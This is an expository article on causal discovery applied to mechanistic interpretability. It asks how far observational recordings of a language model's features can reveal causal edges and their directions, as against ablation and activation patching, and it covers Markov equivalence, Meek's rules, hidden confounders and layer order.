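# Can observation alone orient causal edges between a model's features, or is activation patching needed?

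## What is a causal edge between two features of a model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Many of its results are directed graphs whose nodes are features, which are quantities that a researcher reads from the network's internal activations. An arrow from feature A to feature B means that A affects B. Some researchers draw the arrows based on statistical regularities they find in recordings of the network running undisturbed. Others change a feature during a run and measure what happens downstream.

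Causal discovery, the part of statistics that infers causes from data, developed largely for systems that are hard to experiment on, such as economies and human populations. Neural networks are much easier because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, a researcher can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network with perfect precision. So the question is how far recordings alone can show which features have a causal edge between them and which way it points, and where an experiment is needed.

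A language model reads "The capital city of China is" and answers "Beijing". One of its features is active when the prompt names China, and another when the answer is a capital city, so the two are active together on this prompt. The China feature may activate the capital feature, or the reverse. Or neither may affect the other, and an earlier feature, such as one that responds to geography questions, may activate both.

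Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied almost exactly this case in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They drew an arrow from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next whenever the two activations, compared token by token along a prompt, had a correlation above 0.9. After they removed features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, the graph split into separate clusters, including one for China and one for capital cities. Clusters are defined as having no arrows between them, so the absence of an arrow between these two depends on the correlation threshold, as do the arrows within each cluster.

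### Reading a feature and changing it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four uses of the word "feature": a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an element of a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. In each case, a researcher computes one quantity from the activations and treats it as one variable. For a direction, that quantity is a weighted sum of the activations of a layer's neurons.

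A probe is a simple model trained to predict a property from recorded activations. To find a China direction, a researcher would collect one layer's activations on prompts that do and do not name China, label them, and fit a linear classifier, whose weights define the feature. A good fit shows that the information is present in that layer, but not that the model uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this gap among the known weaknesses of probing.

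A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an error term for whatever it fails to reproduce. Deng and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features per layer and kept the features that ranked among the five strongest at one or more tokens. Features are named afterwards from the texts on which they fire, and the names can mislead. For example, none of the clusters from prompts about Spain had a feature description that mentioned Spain. The dictionary also contains no directed edges between features. Because an SAE can locate concepts without showing how they interact, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learn the graph in a separate step in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*.

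Everything so far uses observational data, meaning activations and outputs recorded while the model runs undisturbed on a set of prompts. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input. Activation patching also overwrites an internal activation during a run, usually with the value it took on a different prompt. For instance, the model might process a question about China with part of its internal state taken from a question about Nigeria.

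Deng and colleagues used ablation to check their clusters. Without ablation, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When they set the China cluster to zero, the most likely answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%). When they set the capital cluster to zero, the model spread its probability over words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing", none above 12%. The model still favored capitals without the China cluster, which counts against the idea that the China cluster activates the capital cluster. This evidence is indirect, because the figures describe the model's output rather than the activity of the capital features.

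In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) measured how suppressing some features affected others in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but barely changed "Texas". So the model processes the place and the request for a capital separately and combines them only at the answer. Part of the agreement between their graph and their experiment is guaranteed by the method, which clamps activations below a chosen layer. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, which also fit the graph, since the model names other state capitals when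 the "Dallas" features are suppressed.

### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with a rule for each one that computes its value from its direct causes and, possibly, from some outside influence. A neural network fits this description closely. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

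where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. X is the only thing that comes from outside. The training process has fixed the functions, and there is no randomness within the network, so the same prompt under the same intervention always gives the same activations.

All the variation in a set of recordings comes from the choice of prompts. A correlation between two features depends on the prompts as much as on the network, so a different set of prompts can change or remove it. The prompt is a causal ancestor of every feature, so two features may fire together merely because the words that trigger them often appear in the same sentence, as "China" and "capital" do.

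Geiger and colleagues define a causal edge in a way that suits deterministic systems. A is a parent of B if changing A can change B while every other variable is held fixed. This only has to happen at one setting of the other variables, even one that no real prompt would produce. The definition also depends on which variables the causal model includes, because leaving out an intermediate step turns an indirect effect into a direct one.

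For neurons, the arrows follow from the architecture and the weights. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, notes that intervening on neurons one at a time only reproduces the wiring that the engineers already know. Features are another matter, because several of them typically overlap on the same neurons. Suppose neurons n₁ and n₂ feed neurons n₃ and n₄ by the rules

n₃ = n₁ + 2n₂, n₄ = 2n₁ + n₂.

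Let feature A be the average of n₁ and n₂, and feature B the difference n₃ − n₄. Adding one unit to both n₁ and n₂ raises A by one. It also raises n₃ and n₄ by three each, so B does not change. In this sense A has no effect on B, even though all four neuron-to-neuron arrows exist. But raising A by increasing n₂ alone would change B. An arrow between features therefore presupposes a rule for how a change in a feature spreads over its neurons. Standard interventions replace a variable's whole mechanism, so they cannot isolate a quantity that shares its neurons with others. Geiger and colleagues extended the usual theory of interventions for this reason.

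### From arrows to independences

A causal graph, or DAG (directed acyclic graph), consists of such arrows and has no cycles. It relates to recorded data through conditional independence. Two variables A and B are independent given C if, once we know C, learning A does not change the probabilities for B, that is, P(B | A, C) = P(B | C).

Three small patterns determine which independences a graph implies.

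- In a **chain**, A → C → B, the ends correlate, and the correlation disappears once C is fixed. If "Dallas" affected "say Austin" only through "Texas", then among prompts with the same "Texas" activation, "Dallas" would carry no further information about "say Austin". (Lindsey and colleagues found shortcut reasoning alongside the two-step route, so in the actual model some dependence may well remain.)
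- In a **fork**, A ← C → B, the ends again correlate and again become independent once C is fixed. This is the case of a geography-question feature that drives both the country feature and the capital feature.
- A **collider**, A → C ← B, behaves the other way round. The ends are independent until someone fixes C, and then they become dependent. Let "say Beijing" fire only when both the China feature and the capital feature do. Among prompts where "say Beijing" stays silent, an active China feature implies that the capital feature is off, even if the two are unrelated across all prompts.

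The general rule is called d-separation. A path between A and B is blocked by a set of variables Z if it contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path, A and B are d-separated given Z, and they are independent given Z in any data that the graph generates. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes d-separation as the basic connection between causes and probabilities. But chains and forks imply the same independences, so recordings often narrow a graph down only to a class of equivalent graphs.

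### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl's notation distinguishes two probabilities that ordinary language conflates. P(B | A = 1) is the probability of B among cases where A happens to be 1, while P(B | do(A = 1)) is the probability of B when somebody sets A to 1. In the graph, the do-operator removes every arrow that points into A and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

How often one feature fires when another is active can differ greatly from how often it fires when a researcher forces the other on. Suppose half of a collection of prompts are geography questions. A country feature A and a capital feature B each fire with probability 0.8 on the geography questions and 0.1 on the rest, independently within each group. There is no causal edge between them. Even so, B fires on 72% of the prompts where A fires, compared with 45% of all prompts. If a researcher forces A on for every prompt,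 B still fires on 45%.

Observation can sometimes recover the second number. If G records whether a prompt is a geography question, and G is the only common cause, then

P(B | do(A)) = Σ_g P(B | A, G = g) P(G = g),

which here is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. Every term on the right comes from recordings. What the formula needs in addition is the graph: the researcher must already know that G is the common cause, that nothing else is, and that B does not affect A. Pearl adds a warning about exactly this three-variable case. When the assumed graph joins every pair of variables, it has no testable implications, so no quantity of observational data can confirm or refute it.

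Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level is not enough to answer questions from a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with a model that refuses harmful requests. The *association* question is whether a layer's activations predict that the model will refuse. The *intervention* question is whether replacing those activations changes how often it refuses. The *counterfactual* question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it complied with. Probes and correlations belong to the first level, and ablation and patching to the second.

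Researchers can test the third level directly in a network by re-running it with one variable changed, whereas, as Pearl says, nobody can re-run a patient who took a drug and see how they fare without it. Bleher sets out the usual three steps: infer the outside conditions that produced the observed case, change the variable in question, and compute the consequences. For a network, the first step is trivial if the researcher has kept the prompt. Joshi and colleagues nonetheless regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a re-run shows only what would have happened had particular activations been different, and claims about features also require evidence that changing those activations changes "the refusal feature" and nothing else.

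### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

In causal discovery, a distribution is faithful to a graph if the graph implies every conditional independence in the distribution. This property, *causal faithfulness*, lets us infer that no arrow joins two variables if they are independent. It fails when effects cancel. Suppose A directly raises B by one unit but also raises C by one unit, which lowers B by one unit. A and B are then independent although an arrow connects them. *Graphical Causal Models* likens such a coincidence to an elaborate conspiracy that almost any change would destroy. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) treats cancellations as a more serious problem because they cause discovery algorithms to delete real arrows, and argues that interventions should take precedence over independence tests.

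Interpretability researchers use "faithfulness" in a different sense. *Circuit faithfulness* is how closely a proposed part of a network, or a simplified account of it, reproduces the behaviour of the whole. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η across the inputs of a task, a definition that does not involve independence.

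A toy network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that a circuit can have perfect circuit faithfulness in a network where causal faithfulness fails. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. With B deleted, A still gives the right output for every input, so the circuit that contains only A has perfect circuit faithfulness even though it omits a working arrow from B to Y. Causal faithfulness fails because B and Y are both known once A is known, which makes them independent given A, and no graph with an arrow from B to Y implies that independence.

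### Whether an edge exists, and which way it points

The example of the China and capital features raises two questions. The first is whether one feature affects the other or they only share an earlier cause. The second is which feature affects the other, if either does. In medicine or economics both questions may be open, but in a feedforward network the order of computation usually determines the direction. If the China feature is in layer 3 and the capital feature is in layer 15, the capital feature cannot affect the China feature within a single forward pass. Two features read from the same activation vector cannot affect each other within that pass, so any correlation between them comes from something earlier.

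Deng and colleagues took the direction of each arrow entirely from the layer numbers, because correlation is symmetric. They had to rely on the correlations for evidence that an arrow exists, but a correlation of 0.9 between features in neighbouring layers would appear if the lower feature drove the upper one, and could also appear if both depended on the same word in the prompt.

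## What can observation alone reveal about a causal graph?

Suppose a researcher records two features over a large set of prompts. Feature A follows a standard normal distribution, and feature B equals 0.8A plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 0.36. B then has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with A is 0.8. A model with the arrow reversed, where B follows a standard normal distribution and A equals 0.8B plus the same kind of noise, gives the same means, variances and correlation. These values determine a joint normal distribution, so both models predict the same distribution of recordings, and no number of recordings can show which one is correct.

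A model with no edge between A and B fits just as well. Let a hidden feature H follow a standard normal distribution, and let A and B each equal 0.894H plus independent noise with variance 0.2. Their correlation is 0.894², or about 0.8. The three models differ only in their predictions for experiments. When a researcher sets A to 2, B averages 1.6 if A drives B, and 0 if B drives A or H drives both.

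The same problem arises with more than two features. For linear models with normal noise, *Algebraic Implicitization Techniques in the Graphical Models Program* (Solus, 2026) gives the general result that two graphs can produce the same distributions exactly when they imply the same conditional independences. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. Other assumptions about the noise, such as a non-normal shape, can make it possible to distinguish graphs within a class. Without such assumptions, observation can reveal only what all the graphs in a class have in common.

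### Which graphs are equivalent

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, begin with four graphs over three variables:

- a → b → c
- a ← b → c
- a ← b ← c
- a → b ← c

The chains a → b → c and a ← b ← c and the fork a ← b → c can all describe the same distributions. The first chain uses P(a), P(b | a) and P(c | b), while the fork uses P(b), P(a | b) and P(c | b). Since P(a)P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b)P(a | b), we can compute either set from the other. The same argument applies to the reversed chain. All three graphs imply only that a and c are independent given b. The collider, a → b ← c, implies that a and c are independent when we don't condition on b.

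Their theorem extends this to graphs of any size. The *skeleton* of a graph is its set of edges without their directions, and two variables are *adjacent* if an edge joins them. A *v-structure* is a collider A → C ← B in which A and B are not adjacent. Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures.

The skeleton is the same throughout a class because the independences determine which variables are adjacent. Some set of other variables separates A and B exactly when no edge joins them. An edge between them cannot be blocked, since it has no middle variable. If there is no edge, at least one of the two, say A, is not a descendant of the other, and conditioning on the parents of B separates them. Any path that enters B through a parent is blocked at that parent. Any other path leaves B along an outgoing arrow, and because A is not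 a descendant of B, the path must meet a collider among B's descendants. Neither that collider nor any of its descendants can be a parent of B, or the graph would have a cycle, so the path is blocked at the collider.

Observation can also reveal v-structures, which are colliders whose parents are not adjacent. Suppose A and B are not adjacent but are connected by a path A – C – B. If the path is a chain or a fork, every set that separates A from B must include C, because otherwise the path stays open. If C is a collider, every separating set must exclude C, because conditioning on C would open the path. Checking whether any one separating set contains C therefore shows whether C is a collider. This test doesn't work when a collider's parents are adjacent, because no set separates them. When three variables are all adjacent, the six ways to direct the edges without a cycle are all equivalent.

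Two graphs with the same adjacencies and v-structures also imply the same independencies. To prove this, Verma and Pearl (1992), in *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation*, take a shortest open path between two variables in one graph and show that it is also open in the other. Suppose a variable on the path were a collider in only one of the graphs. Its two neighbours on the path would have to be adjacent, or the graphs would differ in a v-structure. But then a shorter open path could skip the variable, which contradicts the choice of path. A similar argument handles colliders opened by conditioning on a descendant.

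### Recovering the graph from recordings

The proof doubles as a recipe. Given a list of the conditional independences among a set of variables, the recovery algorithm has three steps.

1. For each pair of variables, search for a set of other variables that makes them independent. If no such set exists, draw an undirected edge between them. Otherwise, note the set.
2. For each pair that is not adjacent but has a common neighbour C, check whether the noted set contains C. If it does not, direct both edges into C.
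3. Direct any remaining edge for which one of the two directions would create a new v-structure or a cycle.

Step 1 requires the most computation. With 20 features, each pair has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 candidate separating sets, so checking every set for every pair takes about 50 million tests. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour's widely used PC algorithm starts with every pair joined and tries small sets first, drawn from the variables still adjacent to the pair. This works well for sparse graphs. But two neighbouring layers with 16,384 sparse autoencoder features each, as in Deng and colleagues' study, contain 268 million cross-layer pairs to test, even before conditioning on other features.

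Consider four features that form the graph A → C ← B with C → D. A could be a China feature, B a capital feature, C a "say Beijing" feature, and D the score that the model gives to the word "Beijing". Suppose the researcher has chosen prompts on which A and B vary independently. Let

C = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise, D = 0.8C + noise,

with noise variances of 0.5 and 0.36, so that every variable has variance 1.

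The researcher sees only the recordings. A and B have a correlation of 0, so they are independent, and their separating set is empty. A and D have a correlation of 0.4, which drops to 0 once C is fixed, and the same is true of B and D. No set separates the other three pairs, so the skeleton is A – C, B – C and C – D. In step 2, A and B are not adjacent and share the neighbour C, which is not in their separating set, so the algorithm draws A → C ← B. As a check, fixing C gives A and B a correlation of −0.33, as expected for a collider. The separating set for A and D does contain C, so C is not a collider between them. Since A → C is already drawn, D → C would make C a collider, so the last edge must be C → D.

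Observation has directed all three edges, because the other seven of the eight ways to direct them imply different independences. Under the Verma–Pearl theorem, then, recordings can reveal the direction of some edges but not others, depending on what surrounds each edge. If the data had included only C and D, the edge between them would have been as ambiguous as the one in the two-feature example.

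### Meek's rules

Step 3 is to find the edges that have only one possible direction. Checking every graph in the class would find them, but the class may be huge. Meek (1995), in *Causal Inference and Causal Explanation with Background Knowledge*, showed that three local rules are enough.

- R1: If A → B, the edge B – C is undirected, and A and C are not adjacent, then B → C. The opposite direction would create the v-structure A → B ← C, which step 2 would already have found.
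- R2: If A → B → C and the edge A – C is undirected, then A → C. The opposite direction would create a cycle.
- R3: Suppose A has undirected edges to B, C and D, that B → D and C → D, and that B and C are not adjacent. Then A → D. If D pointed to A instead, R2 would force B → A and C → A, and these two arrows would form a new v-structure.

The four-feature example needed only R1. In general, a researcher applies the rules over and over until none of them directs another edge.

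Each rule is sound, meaning that it directs an edge only if the edge points that way in every graph in the class. The rules are also complete, by Meek's completeness theorem. Any edge left undirected after R1 to R3 points one way in some graph in the class and the other way in another, so no further analysis of the same independences could direct it. The resulting graph, with some edges directed and others not, is called a *completed pattern*, essential graph or CPDAG.

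Sometimes a researcher already knows the direction of certain edges, for example from the order of layers in a neural network. R1 to R3 can then miss directions that follow from this knowledge, so a fourth rule is necessary. Suppose four features W, X, Y and Z are all adjacent to one another except X and Z, and there are no v-structures. Observation directs none of the five edges, and the class contains ten graphs. If the researcher learns that X → Y, R1 gives Y → Z, but R1 to R3 direct no further edges. Yet W must point to Z. If Z pointed to W, then Y → Z → W would force Y → W by R2, and X → Y → W would force X → W. X and Z would then both point to W without being adjacent, which is a new v-structure.

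Under R4, if X → Y → Z, X and Z are not adjacent, and W is adjacent to all three with undirected edges to X and Z, then W → Z. In the example, knowing one direction determines the direction of two more edges and reduces the class from ten graphs to three. Meek proved that R1 to R4 together are complete for any consistent set of required and forbidden arrows. Verma and Pearl's 1992 method finds one member of a class by repeatedly choosing a direction for an undirected edge and applying the rules. They allowed for undoing a choice that led to a contradiction, but conjectured that this would never be necessary, and Meek's proof confirmed their conjecture.

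### How many graphs remain

The number of graphs in an equivalence class varies widely. A chain of n variables with no colliders has n equivalent versions, because any one of the variables can be the root, with every arrow pointing away from it. For a chain of five features, five of the 16 possible sets of directions are therefore equivalent. A graph in which every pair of variables is adjacent has no v-structures and implies no independences, so each of the n! orderings of the variables gives an equivalent graph. For ten variables, that is 3,628,800 graphs.

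*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2001) describes a program that sorted every causal graph with up to ten variables into its Markov equivalence class. The paper's counts and ratios give the following totals for the smaller cases.

| Variables | Causal graphs | Equivalence classes | Classes with a single graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
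| 3 | 25 | 11 | 4 |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 59 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 2,616 |

The row for three variables is easy to check by hand. The graph without edges is alone in its class. A single edge can join any of three pairs, and each pair gives one class of two graphs. Two edges can also be placed in three ways, and each placement gives one class containing only the collider and another containing the two chains and the fork. The triangle gives one class of six graphs. The totals are 1 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 11 classes and 1 + 6 + 12 + 6 = 25 graphs.

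With ten variables, the average Markov equivalence class still contains only 3.7 graphs. Schmid and Sly (2022) proved in *On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes of Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* that the ratio of graphs to classes approaches a constant as the number of variables grows, and cite simulations that put the constant at about 3.94. The same simulations suggest that roughly one graph in 14 is the only member of its class, so observation alone could determine the direction of all its edges.

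These averages are less encouraging than they look, because they weight every graph equally and most graphs are dense. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) argues that useful causal structures tend to be sparse, and proves that sparse graphs typically belong to very large classes. If the average number of neighbours per variable stays fixed at six or more while the number of variables n grows, a typical class contains at least 2^(c·n/log² n) graphs, for some constant c > 0.

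Reversing an arrow from v to w keeps the graph in its equivalence class exactly when v and w have the same parents, apart from v itself. In a sparse graph, many variables without parents have a child with no other parent, so the arrow between the two is reversible. If k such arrows share no variables, each can be reversed independently, so the class contains at least 2ᵏ graphs.

A large equivalence class can also make the problem look harder than it is. Twenty separate reversible arrows produce more than a million equivalent graphs, but only 20 directions are unknown, and knowing which feature in each pair comes from the earlier layer would determine all of them.

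### What the method assumes

The reasoning so far starts from a correct list of independences and a graph that accounts for all of them. Inferring such a graph from recordings requires several assumptions.

The Markov condition requires each variable to be independent of its non-descendants given its parents. This lets us read independences off a graph by d-separation. Solus notes that the condition holds whenever each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term, with the noise terms independent of one another. In a neural network, a feature's "noise" is everything else that varies with the prompt, and the noise terms of two features may well depend on the same words.

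Conversely, causal faithfulness requires every independence in the data to follow from the graph. Verma and Pearl concede that one can always choose parameters that produce extra independences, but cite a proof by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that such coincidences have probability zero under reasonable conditions. That argument concerns parameters that vary freely, but a neural network's parameters come from training. Verma and Pearl also set aside variables that are exact functions of others, which need a more refined version of d-separation. This exception matters here because a neural network's features are exact functions of the prompt.

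Observation can reveal some failures of faithfulness. Suppose A and B are independent coin flips and C is 1 when they differ. Any two of the three variables are independent, so the recovery algorithm draws no edges. A graph without edges implies that A and B remain independent when C is fixed, but A and C together determine B. The algorithm in Verma and Pearl's 1992 paper ends by comparing the finished graph with the full list of independences, and would reject this one.

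Researchers can introduce selection bias when they filter their data, because filtering on a common effect of two features conditions on a collider. Suppose a country feature and a capital feature are each active on half of all prompts, independently of each other, and a researcher keeps only the prompts where at least one is active. In the remaining data, the capital feature is active on every prompt where the country feature is inactive, but on only half of the others. The algorithm would then draw a false edge between them. Keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly carries the same risk, because the answer is a common effect of many features.

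Finally, there must be enough data, and the tests must suit it. According to Verma and Pearl, the number of samples needed to test whether two variables are independent given a set S grows exponentially with the size of S. This is a real obstacle for features that are rarely active, even though it is easy to run a model on more prompts. If three independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, a given pair is active together on about one token in 10,000, and all three on about one in a million. The test must also suit sparse features, which are zero most of the time and so are far from normally distributed. A correlation of zero establishes independence for jointly normal variables, but not in general.

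### When common causes are hidden

The recovery algorithm also assumes that the data include every common cause of any two recorded variables. This assumption, called *causal sufficiency*, is implausible for features because a graph covers only a small part of what the network computes. Verma and Pearl address the problem with *embedded* causal models, in which only some of the variables in a graph are observable.

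They summarise what observation reveals about such a model in an *embedded pattern*. An edge means that no set of recorded variables separates the two variables it joins. An arrowhead at B on the edge between A and B means that B does not cause A. If that is the only arrowhead (A → B), observation may not settle whether A causes B or a hidden variable causes both. If both ends have arrowheads (A ↔ B), neither variable causes the other and they share a hidden cause. An edge without arrowheads leaves all of these possibilities open.

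In the four-feature example, the recordings still rule out that C causes A or B, but each might merely share a hidden cause with C. The arrow from C to D still means that C causes D. If C and D had a hidden common cause, C would be a collider on the path from A to D, and fixing C would make A and D dependent. In the data, fixing C makes them independent. In Verma and Pearl's terms, C is a *genuine cause* of D, meaning that it causes D in every model consistent with the data, whereas A is only a *potential cause* of C. So if the assumptions about faithfulness, selection and data hold, recordings can sometimes establish that one feature affects another even when the researcher has missed many other features.

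They can also establish that two correlated features share a hidden cause. Let Q be a country feature and R a capital feature, neither of which affects the other, and let both depend on a geography feature H that nobody recorded. Suppose the data also include a feature P that affects only Q, and a feature S that affects only R:

P → Q ← H → R ← S.

P is independent of R, and Q is independent of S, without conditioning on any other feature. Step 2 of the algorithm therefore directs P → Q ← R and Q → R ← S, which puts arrowheads at both ends of the edge between Q and R. No causal graph over only the four recorded features can contain such an edge, so the 1992 algorithm, which looks for a graph without hidden variables, would stop and report failure. The embedded pattern correctly contains Q ↔ R, which indicates a hidden common cause. This inference requires P and S, because the correlation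 between Q and R alone can't show whether Q causes R, R causes Q, or a hidden variable causes both.

Hidden causes can also add edges to the skeleton where there is no direct effect. Suppose a "Dallas" feature affects a "say Austin" feature only through a "Texas" feature, and some unrecorded feature H affects both "Texas" and "say Austin". If we don't condition on "Texas", "Dallas" and "say Austin" are dependent through it. If we do, we open the path "Dallas" → "Texas" ← H → "say Austin", on which "Texas" is a collider. No set of recorded features separates "Dallas" from "say Austin", so the algorithm draws an edge between them. Verma and Pearl call the path through H an *inducing path* because every recorded variable between its ends is a collider and every collider on it is an ancestor of one of the ends. An edge in an embedded pattern may therefore represent an inducing path rather than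 a direct effect.

Jahn and colleagues study graphs that mark hidden common causes with double-headed arrows and allow a pair of variables to have both such an arrow and an ordinary one. If all these graphs on n variables are equally likely, the average size of a graph's equivalence class is at least 2 to the power of a constant times n². Equivalent graphs without hidden causes always have the same skeleton, but a graph in this larger family has, on average, exponentially many equivalents that all differ in which pairs are adjacent. The independences therefore often don't determine whether an edge exists. The proof relies on substructures in which an arrow can be added or deleted without changing any independence, and Jahn and colleagues leave open whether families of graphs that exclude these substructures have smaller classes.

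## How much do layer order and the shape of the data add?

A researcher who records features from a feedforward network knows the order in which the network computed them. Within one forward pass, an activation in layer 10 cannot affect one in layer 3. Meek's (1995) method accepts this kind of knowledge as a list of required and forbidden arrows, and Meek mentions temporal order as a source of it. The method does not handle partial orders directly, but a layer order is easy to convert into a list by forbidding every arrow from a later layer to an earlier one. *On the Representation of Causal Background Knowledge and its Applications* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that constraints on individual arrows can fully express any statement of the form "X is not a cause of Y".

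Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also have an order within each layer. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then an MLP step processes each token separately. In models that read from left to right, later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. But the layer order holds only within one pass. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a feature in layer 20 at one token can affect a feature in layer 3 at the next. If a researcher averages each feature over a whole generated answer, the layer numbers no longer rule out either direction.

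### What an order determines

In *Do we become wiser with time?*, Bang and Didelez (2023) study variables that fall into ordered groups, or *tiers*, such as the waves of a health study. An edge between two tiers must point to the later one, so only edges within a tier can stay undirected. Their example has seven variables and seven edges, and the independences direct two of the edges. A and B belong to the first tier, C, D and E to the second, and F and G to the third. The tiers direct two more edges, A → C and C → F. Meek's first rule then gives C → D and F → G, because the opposite directions would create new v-structures. Only the edge between A and B remains undirected.

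Knowledge about the earliest variables helps most. In the same example, knowing only that A and B come before the other five directs as many edges as knowing all three tiers. A different order with four tiers, which puts A, B and C together in the first, leaves the edge between A and C undirected as well.

If every feature comes from a different layer, each tier contains one feature and the order directs every edge in the skeleton. It also offers a simpler way to find the skeleton. Number the features X₁, …, Xₙ in the order of computation. Wocjan, Janzing and Beth (2002), in *Required sample size for learning sparse Bayesian networks with many variables*, define the parents of Xⱼ as a minimal set Pⱼ of its predecessors that screens off the rest:

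P(xⱼ | pⱼ) = P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁).

Once we know the parents, the other predecessors add no information about Xⱼ. "Minimal" means that the equation fails if we drop any member of the set.

If every combination of values has a positive probability, each variable has only one minimal set, so the order determines a unique graph. Suppose that P and Q are both minimal sets for Xⱼ, and that P contains a variable V that Q does not. The probabilities for Xⱼ depend only on Q, so changing V while holding every other predecessor fixed does not change those probabilities. We could then drop V from P, which contradicts the assumption that P is minimal. So P contains nothing outside Q, and by symmetry the two sets are equal.

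The argument needs positive probabilities because it changes V while holding the other features fixed. Suppose a country feature in layer 8 and its copy in layer 9 always have the same value, and a feature in layer 10 depends on the country. Once either copy is known, the other adds no information about the layer 10 feature, so there are two minimal sets and two graphs. *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) gives a weaker sufficient condition, the *intersection property* of conditional independence, but exact copies violate that too.

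When the recordings include every common cause, a feature's true parents screen off its other predecessors, so the unique minimal set can contain only true parents. It includes all of them if each one helps predict the feature once we know the others, which is a weaker requirement than causal faithfulness. For example, if A's direct effect on B cancels its effect through C, the algorithm in the previous section would delete the arrow from A to B. But if we know that the order is A, C, B, we keep the arrow because A still helps predict B once we know C.

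In a linear model, regressing each feature on all the features before it identifies its parents, which are the features with non-zero coefficients. Wocjan and colleagues show that if no variable has more than a fixed number of parents, the number of samples needed grows at most linearly with the number of variables.

### Hidden common causes

When an early feature A correlates with a late feature B, layer order rules out B → A, but it doesn't show whether A causes B, a hidden common cause affects them, or both. In an embedded pattern, the edge therefore has an arrowhead at B and is left open at A. The previous section described two features with a correlation of 0.8 that both depended on a hidden feature H. If A is the one from the earlier layer, regressing B on A gives a coefficient of 0.8, as it would if A drove B.

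Recordings of features leave out much that could act as a hidden common cause. Joshi and colleagues list "feature completeness" among the assumptions behind claims based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), meaning that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) infer feature graphs by regression with the layer order fixed in advance. They acknowledge that the assumption that their recordings contain all common causes holds only approximately, because of the SAE's reconstruction error and the residual stream. The residual stream is a running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output and from which all later layers read, so an early layer can influence a much later one without passing through any of the recorded features in between.

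The SAE error can create false arrows even when the dictionary contains a feature for every step. Suppose a "Dallas" signal D affects a "say Austin" signal S only through a "Texas" signal T, with

T = D + u, S = T,

where D and u are independent normal variables with variance 1. Suppose the SAE's "Texas" feature is an imperfect reading, T′ = T + e, where e is independent and also has variance 1. The best prediction of S from D and T′ is then 0.5D + 0.5T′. A regression would draw a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" with a weight of 0.5, although the direct effect is zero. A perfect reading of T would have given D a weight of zero.

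Words that often appear together can also act as a hidden common cause. In a graph for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Yin and colleagues found an arrow from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to a feature in layer 12 for words ending in "-self". They call this correlation spurious and suggest that it arose because the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. Researchers can't solve this problem by conditioning on the full prompt, even though it is on record, because the prompt fixes the value of every feature and leaves no variation to learn from.

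How much a hidden cause distorts a graph depends on the system. *Mask2Cause* (2026) reports a test on time series, where time supplies the order as layers do in a network. One hidden variable drove four of the ten recorded variables, about as strongly as the recorded variables drove one another. In a linear system, false edges among those four scored 10% to 22% higher than other false edges, depending on how the researchers trained the method. In the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere, the difference was 1%.

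*Fast causal inference* (FCI), an algorithm designed for hidden causes, can also use an order. Andrews, Spirtes and Cooper (2020) prove in *On the Completeness of Causal Discovery in the Presence of Latent Confounding* that FCI with tiers finds every causal conclusion that the independences and the tiers together support. Their proof assumes that no hidden cause joins variables in different tiers that have no causal path between them. Bang and Didelez call this assumption "often implausible". It is especially implausible in a language model, where one word can affect features in layers 3 and 15 by separate routes.

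### Features in the same layer

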